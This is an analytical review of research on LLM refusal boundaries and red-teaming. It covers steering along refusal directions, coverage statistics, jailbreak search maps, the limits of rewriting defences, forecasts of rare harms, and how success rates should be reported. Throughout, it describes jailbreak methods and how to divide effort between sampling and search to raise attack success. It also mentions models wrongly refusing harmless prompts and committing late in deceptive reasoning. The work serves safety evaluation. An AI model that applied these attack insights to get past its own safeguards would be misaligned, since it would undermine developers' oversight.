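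Strengths are also hard to compare across layers. At a deeper layer of Gemma-2-2B, the same nominal strengths applied about 2.5 times as much force, and the model's output broke down. A change that looks sharper at one layer may only reflect that each unit of strength applies more force there.

### Does position along the direction predict a refusal?

If refusal depended only on how far a prompt's activation lies along the refusal direction, every prompt would switch between refusal and compliance at the same position, and prompts that started closer to that position would need less steering.

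Requests that look more like harmful ones seem to need a smaller push before the model refuses them. Among prompts that Llama hadn't already refused, the median prompt switched to refusal at a strength of 2 for one set of harmless but risky-looking requests, 4 for another such set, and 6 for ordinary requests.

Position also separates the two kinds of prompt fairly well. In the datasets Bodin and colleagues used, the averages for refusal and compliance prompts were 2.7 standard deviations apart along the direction on Llama and 3.3 on Tülu. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 8.5% of the prompts on Llama and 5% on Tülu. But the groups are based on the responses in the datasets, so these figures don't measure how well position predicts the model's behaviour.

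Joad and colleagues came closer to testing that. They computed the usual refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. They computed a second direction by comparing harmless prompts that it refused with harmless prompts that it answered. If Gemma refused harmless prompts because of movement along the usual refusal direction, the two directions should be similar. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.10, so the mistaken refusals differed from the correct answers almost entirely along other directions.

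The similarity rose to 0.39, however, when Joad and colleagues computed the usual direction from a benchmark of risky-looking prompts. For harmful prompts, the difference between those Gemma refused and those it answered had a similarity of about 0.47 with the usual direction. A prompt's position along the usual direction therefore gives some information about which harmful requests the model will answer, but less about which harmless ones it will wrongly refuse.

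One explanation is that a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts partly measures whether the model recognises harm. Bodin and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model could then recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse one it recognises as harmless.

Changes with no obvious connection to refusal can also flip whether a model refuses a borderline prompt. On Llama, the random vector cut refusals of the harmless but risky-looking requests from 32% to 10%. It had almost no effect on Tülu, and Bodin and colleagues tried only one random direction on each model. Still, the Llama result shows that a prompt can be near a boundary in directions other than the one researchers chose to measure.

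In the many-shot experiments by Chen and colleagues, attacks often failed even after the internal state had crossed to the harmless side. A prompt's position on one or two internal axes helps to estimate the risk of a flip, but these results are further evidence that it doesn't determine the outcome.

### Models that reason before they answer

The dose-response curves above come from models that start answering immediately, so the last token before the response is a sensible place to look for a decision about refusal. A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its final answer, and the decision to refuse or comply can be made at any point in them.

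*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* resamples reasoning sentence by sentence, which is one way to look for the point where a model commits to refusing. Merrill and Srivastava found that models commit late in deceptive reasoning. If refusals are similar, a refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt could be measured too early to capture the choice.

Each reasoning trace can turn suddenly toward refusal or compliance even if the refusal rate changes gradually from prompt to prompt, as with any fork within a response. Testers therefore have to sample whole traces for each prompt to measure the boundary in a reasoning model. If they reuse one trace, they measure only what happens after that trace.

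### Why smooth steering doesn't mean smooth prompts

Steering curves describe how behaviour changes with distance inside the model. To apply them to prompts, one also needs to know how far an edit moves the model's internal state. Let h(x) be the full internal state that prompt x produces at some layer. If harm probability changes by at most L per unit of distance in that space, then for two prompts x and x′

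|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

where ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ is the distance between the two states. Even if L is small, harm probability can change a lot when one edit produces a large distance.

At the steepest point of Llama's curve for ordinary requests, the refusal rate rises by about 32 percentage points per unit of strength, so an edit that moved prompts by 0.1 units along the direction would change the rate by about 3 points. But changing a single noun can turn a question about software into one about weapons. If that change moved the prompt by two units, which is less than two-thirds of the distance between the average refusal and compliance examples, it could carry the prompt across most of the transition at once, skipping the intermediate states that steering passes through.

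Steering can also reach states that prompts may never produce. The median ordinary request flipped to refusal at a strength of 6, about 1.9 times the distance between the two averages. Harmful prompts evidently don't need to be that far along the direction for the model to refuse them, probably because they change the activations at many tokens and layers, so the change at any one layer can be smaller. The repetitive text at high strengths also suggests that steering has taken the model outside its normal range.

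Steering also lasts longer than a prompt edit. Bodin and colleagues added the vector at the last prompt token and at every token of the response. A prompt edit can influence later tokens, but it doesn't keep pushing the activations in the same direction as the model writes. A steered model may therefore keep complying where an unsteered one would return to refusing.

For the same reasons, a sharp change under steering wouldn't prove a sharp boundary between prompts. The change might occur in states that no prompt reaches, or real edits to a prompt might approach it in many small steps. Angell and colleagues used a steered copy of a model to estimate rare harms, but they avoided this problem by weighting each response by its probability under the original model, a correction that a steering curve alone lacks.

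Researchers could relate changes in a prompt to changes in activations by taking two prompts that differ by one word and recording the activations for each. They could then move the model's state from one to the other in small steps, sampling many responses at each step. The distance between the end points would measure how much the edit changes the model's internal state, and the sampled responses would show how steeply behaviour changes along the way.

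## What the shape of the boundary means for red-teaming coverage

Until researchers make such measurements, testers have to interpret their results without knowing the shape of the boundary. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures before other people do. A team may send thousands of prompts and get only refusals, but users will soon send millions of different ones. Coverage is the part of this larger set that the team can draw conclusions about from its results.

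### How far one clean result extends

If a tester samples 100 responses to one prompt and all of them are harmless, then with 95% confidence the prompt's harm probability is below about 0.03, or −3.5 in log-odds. The bound for similar prompts also depends on how much one edit can add to the log-odds. The table uses the slopes from the invented twenty-edit example to calculate the highest harm probability that a nearby prompt could have.

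| Shape | Most that one edit adds to the log-odds | After 1 edit | After 5 edits | After 25 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Steep S-curve | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.18 | over 0.99 |
| Cliff | 8 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Where the boundary is a gentle slope, a red-teaming result is still informative about prompts dozens of edits away from the one tested. On a steep S-curve it is informative for a few edits, and next to a cliff it applies only to the tested prompt.

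These are worst cases, because they assume that every edit pushes towards harm. A cliff can also be easy to find. If harm probability jumps just once along a path of 1,000 edits, a tester can locate the jump with about ten prompts by trying the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the jump, and so on. This method fails on a rugged surface, where a harmful region can lie between two harmless prompts. The number and size of the harmful regions can therefore matter more for coverage than how sharp their edges are.

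### Random tests for scattered pockets

On a rugged surface, a tester can treat each prompt as an independent draw from a pool instead of reasoning about its neighbours. If harmful pockets contain 1 in 10,000 of the pool's prompts, and every prompt in a pocket gives a harmful response, n random tests find at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This probability is 9.5% for 1,000 tests and 95% for 30,000. If prompts in the pockets give harmful responses only 30% of the time, and the tester samples each prompt once, reaching 95% takes about 100,000 tests.

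By the same arithmetic, if n random tests produce no harmful responses, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful responses per million prompts of the same kind.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester considers harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 equally likely, and no others possible. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same run lowers it only to 44%.

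A benchmark can be good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates that if the higher of the two harm rates being compared is below about 1 in 70,000, a run of up to 100,000 tests with no harmful outputs can't halve the odds of that rate.

### Smoothness and the number of dimensions

If harm probability has a bounded rate of change, testing one prompt also bounds the harm probability of nearby prompts, but there may be far too many neighbourhoods to test. If we describe prompts on scales from 0 to 1 and divide each scale into ten equal parts, two scales give 100 cells and ten scales give 10 billion. The distance from a cell's centre to its corners also rises, from 0.07 to 0.16, so a test at the centre gives a looser bound for the rest of the cell.

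Smoothness therefore helps with coverage only if few dimensions matter. Biroli's experiments give some reason to hope that few do, because small shifts in one direction changed the harm rate far more than random shifts did. But a tester would first have to find the important directions, which Biroli did with access to the model's activations.

A smooth surface also makes similar tests redundant. Kaur's calculations assume roughly independent trials, and 25 rewrites of one request are not independent if they tend to get the same result. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with a standard formula:

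effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 40 requests, 25 rewrites of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 tests give only as much information about the average harm rate as 77 independent tests would.

For guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, researchers can sometimes certify whole regions instead of testing prompts one by one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) fitted a statistical distribution to harmful prompts in a classifier's internal space, then calculated how much of that distribution its guarantees covered. The share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. A more cautious threshold raised the GPT-2 figure to 98% and the BERT figure to 100% but left the Llama figure at 80%, and such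 a threshold would normally flag more harmless prompts. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts that resemble those in the fitted distribution, and it applies to the classifier's output, not to what a chat model would write.

### A map with two dimensions

Munshi and colleagues tried to describe the boundary with a grid of only two dimensions, indirection and claimed authority. They ran 15,000 queries on each model using MAP-Elites, a search method designed to fill every cell of the grid by repeatedly altering prompts it has already found.

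The shares of harmful cells (93.9% for Llama-3-8B, 64.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini) count only the cells that the search filled, which made up 63% of the grid for Llama-3-8B, 36% for GPT-OSS-20B and 72% for GPT-5-Mini. The abstract gives 63% as the highest coverage, which contradicts the 72% for GPT-5-Mini in the results. Other search methods filled different numbers of cells with the same number of queries. TAP, in the table, is an attack like PAIR that explores several branches of rewrites and drops the weak ones.

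| Search method | Llama-3-8B: filled | Llama-3-8B: harmful | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 |

The table omits GCG because its reported results for Llama-3-8B are impossible: 45 cells filled, of which 173 were harmful.

MAP-Elites found more harmful cells than any other method on both models, but on GPT-OSS-20B it left empty at least 168 cells that PAIR filled. Their combined map would have at most 219 harmful cells out of at least 395, or at most 55%, even if the two methods never found the same harmful cell. The 64.3% figure therefore depends on the search method as well as the model.

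The share of harmful cells is also not the chance that a user gets a harmful answer, because the map gives unusual prompts the same weight as common ones. Random prompts reached only 33 cells of the Llama grid in 15,000 queries, so many of the other cells must hold unusual combinations of indirection and authority.

Munshi and colleagues describe the harmful regions as extended basins on smooth surfaces, although they also call GPT-OSS-20B's surface rough and fragmented. Keeping only the most harmful prompt in each cell can produce a smooth plateau by itself. The Llama search made about 38 queries for each cell it filled. If 7% of the prompts in every cell were harmful, 38 random tries per cell would make about 94% of the cells look harmful. The real search was neither random nor even, so this isn't an estimate for Llama, but it shows that a plateau can appear even when most prompts in every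 cell are harmless.

The axes are uncertain too, because GPT-5-Mini scored each prompt's indirection and authority. Each cell is only 0.04 wide, so a small scoring error puts a prompt in the wrong cell. Llama's map has narrow channels of lower harm at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and Munshi and colleagues suggest that Llama has thresholds for recognising authority. Rounding could also explain the channels. If GPT-5-Mini tends to give scores in multiples of 0.05, few prompts will land in the rows from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80, and the channels may be gaps in the data.

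GPT-5-Mini's maximum harm score of exactly 0.50 probably comes from the scoring formula. The formula appears to weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probability scores equally, so a response that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.50. GCG hit the same ceiling on GPT-OSS-20B. The result is still good news about GPT-5-Mini, but it doesn't mean the model's behaviour levels off just below a harm threshold.

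Harmful cells also appear outside small open models. With 3,000 queries per model, Munshi and colleagues found prompts that scored above 0.97 on average across runs for all five additional models they tried. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 85 of the 145 filled cells were harmful.

### Defences that rewrite the prompt

A developer who has such a map might try to remove the harmful basins by rewriting prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that one class of rewriting defence can't make every prompt safe. Let f(x) be a continuous harm score, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The defence D replaces each prompt x with D(x). The proof assumes that D is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and that it leaves safe prompts unchanged. It also assumes that the space of prompts is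 connected, meaning in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

1. Because the space is connected, some prompt z on the boundary, with f(z) = τ, has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it.
2. The defence leaves all of those safe prompts unchanged.
3. Because the defence is continuous, it must leave z unchanged as well.
4. So z still scores τ, and the defence has failed to bring every prompt below the threshold.

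Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but its conclusion is modest. The theorem would still hold if a defence left one prompt exactly at the threshold and brought all the others just below it.

A second theorem limits how much the defence can achieve near z:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L × K × distance(x, z)

L is the greatest rate at which the harm score changes, and K is the greatest factor by which the defence stretches distances between prompts. A steeper surface has a larger L, which weakens the limit, so the argument constrains defences most when harm changes gradually.

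A third theorem shows that some prompts stay above the threshold if harm rises fast enough in one direction and changes slowly in the directions the defence moves prompts. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this condition never holds on a surface that is equally steep in every direction.

Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B and reported no violations of the second theorem's limit. But they estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13 to 23. With those values and a threshold of 0.5, the limit falls below zero at distances greater than about 0.006, which is about a seventh of a cell on their grid. Harm scores can't be negative, so no result beyond that distance could violate the limit.

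The defences' measured effects are more informative. With a rewriter that followed written principles, the share of filled cells that were harmful only fell from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the number of filled cells fell from 394 to 117, and only 27.3% of the original harmful cells were still harmful. Almost all of the others must have become empty, since at most ten of the remaining 117 cells were safe. A cell may be empty because the defence worked or because the search didn't reach it. More of the original harmful cells stayed harmful with a paraphrasing defence (70.0%) and with a filter for improbable text (76.5%).

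Rewriting prompts may not be able to remove every basin on its own, but the theorems don't apply to refusing or blocking a prompt, safety training, or filtering the model's output, so developers can use those defences as well.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Testers who can't cover the space can still sample prompts, estimate each one's harm probability and forecast how bad the worst of a larger number will be. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ. The chance that all of n independent prompts stay at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ, so

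chance that the worst of n prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 prompts has a harm probability above 0.5, the chance that a sample includes at least one such prompt is 9.5% for 100 prompts, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. This calculation works even on a rugged surface because it assumes nothing about neighbouring prompts, but it requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the sample.

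F is hard to estimate for prompts more dangerous than any in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law to the ten highest probabilities in a sample and extended it to more dangerous prompts. Under this law, −ln(p) for the most dangerous 1 in n prompts falls by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have a harm probability of at least 0.0001, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.01. Between these two thresholds, −ln(p) halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold step, the forecast is at least 0.1 for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and at least 0.32 for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. A team that tested 1,000 prompts and saw no harm probability above 1% would therefore expect much higher probabilities when testing at a larger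 scale.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts that asked about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 further prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

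Most of these tests forecast the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the probability of harm. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

Angell and colleagues applied the idea to judged harm. They estimated F from a random 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and used it to forecast the worst harm probability among the other 70%. The forecasts closely matched the results at several thresholds.

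That test was easy for two reasons. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so the forecasts needed little extrapolation. The rewrites were also split at random, so nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. The test therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of those requests, but not about new requests.

A forecast can also miss a rare kind of prompt. If 1 in 100,000 prompts belongs to a group with a harm probability of 0.9, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one, and the trend in the other prompts may not reveal the group. Attackers make this problem worse by searching for such prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the distribution of prompts, and they warn that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

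Testers can estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 types have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.6%.

A developer who keeps checking an ordinary 95% upper limit and stops as soon as it looks low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop when the limit falls below a chosen level. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than limits based on the classic estimate.

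The method does not require smoothness, but it does not estimate how often known failures will recur. Li, Hays and colleagues extended it to cases where test tasks differ from deployment tasks in a known way, but developers rarely know in advance how attackers will change their prompts.

### More prompts, more samples or a better search

With a fixed number of responses, a tester who wants to find at least one harmful response should usually try new prompts rather than resample old ones. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. Sampling one response from each of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly find a harmful one, but sampling 100 responses from each of ten prompts will find one only 9.6% of the time. If every prompt instead produced harm 1% of the time, both plans would almost certainly succeed. New prompts are never worse on average, as long as they take no more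 effort than extra samples, and they help most when prompts differ sharply in how often they produce harm.

Extra samples of one variation lose their value faster for some language models than for others. In the barrier model that Biroli fitted, these samples are at first worth about as much as new variations, but returns diminish once their number approaches e^α, where α is the typical baseline barrier. e^α is about 15 samples for Gemma-2-9B, 6 for Qwen2.5-3B and fewer than 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose variations differ most in harm probability.

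Testers who want to measure the shape of a boundary or forecast the worst prompt, rather than just find a failure, must estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output. Without access to the model's weights, they can usually do this only by sampling each prompt repeatedly.

Guided search improves prompts instead of drawing them at random. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling responses to it. Standard attacks use nearly all the computation to improve the prompt, and their success is then judged on a single greedy response. Moving some of the computation to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, or matched the standard attack with as little as one hundredth of the computation. The four models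 tested were small and open, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two had extra protection against jailbreaks.

The best way to divide effort between optimising a prompt and sampling responses depends on how far the prompt starts from the boundary. Beyer and colleagues found that attacks on vulnerable models may need little optimisation before sampling becomes effective, while attacks on robust models need a lot.

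Forecasts can help red-teamers decide how to spend a fixed budget. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing test prompts, one of which was better but cost 10 to 100 times as much. Their forecasts picked the model that made better use of the budget in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' outcomes differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

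A failed search for harmful outputs can be much stronger evidence of safety than a random test that finds none, but only if the search is much more likely to succeed on an unsafe model than on a safe one. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If unsafe models produce harmful output on 1 in 1,000 benchmark prompts and safe ones on 1 in 2,000, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful output. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety. These rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones.

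Guided search also produces test sets that don't represent ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong places. If a search by one method finds no failures, that result covers only the kinds of prompt the method can produce.

Training a model on attacks that are too similar can make its defence worse. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, cites a case in which developers trained a model on automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* recommends reporting the number of distinct techniques a test covers alongside the attack success rate.

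### What to report with a success rate

An attack success rate depends on how hard the testers tried. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that wraps requests in nested fiction and one that rewrites them repeatedly. The fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five responses, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

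The choice of judge matters as much. In the same study's test of repeated requests, keyword matching counted all 50 requests to Llama 2 7B as successful at least once in 100 tries, a language-model judge counted half, and an informal check by a person gave about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that a report state:

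- what counts as harmful, including any cut-off on the judge's score
- whether the rate counts individual responses or requests with at least one harmful response
- how many attempts each attack made, when it stopped and what other models or tools it used
- the temperature and other sampling settings
- how often the unmodified requests succeed with the same number of attempts
- how well the judge agrees with independent labels across attacks and languages
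- how the testers chose the requests, and how much results vary between complete runs.

It also recommends showing success at several budgets. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which compared attacks that span several messages, likewise found that for some methods the success rate partly reflected how much search the testers allowed.

Even at a fixed budget, the success rate doesn't show how quickly an attack works. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) therefore reports success within five attempts, the average number of attempts and the compute used. If one attack succeeds on 60% of requests at the first attempt and another succeeds on 60% at the fifth, both have the same success rate within five attempts. But the first averages 2.6 attempts and the second averages 5, if each failure counts as five attempts.

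The success rate of an attack's best version can also understate how many requests are vulnerable. If one version breaks requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks requests 31 to 60, the best version breaks 40%, but the two together break 60%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found this pattern in two families of attack, including PAIR. It proposes reporting how typical the best result is and how many more requests the other versions break.

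Small differences between jailbreak success rates may be noise. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 models on 400 prompts each, which gives a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points. For a single category of harm, with 80 prompts, the margin grows to 11 points. The judge also agreed less well with a human reviewer on models with higher success rates.

Judge error could explain very low rates of harmful answers. Several of the safest models had a measured rate of about 1.8% on plain requests, which a judge could produce by wrongly flagging 1.8% of harmless responses.

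Pal's results also show why changes in success rates are easier to compare in log-odds. Putting requests inside published jailbreak templates raised the success rate by 59 percentage points on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 11.8% to 70.8%, but by only 7.6 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 1.8% to 9.4%. In log-odds, the increases were 2.9 and 1.7. Across all 12 models, the ranking by success rate was almost the same for plain requests as for jailbreak templates, but the rates for plain requests greatly underestimated how often each model could fail.
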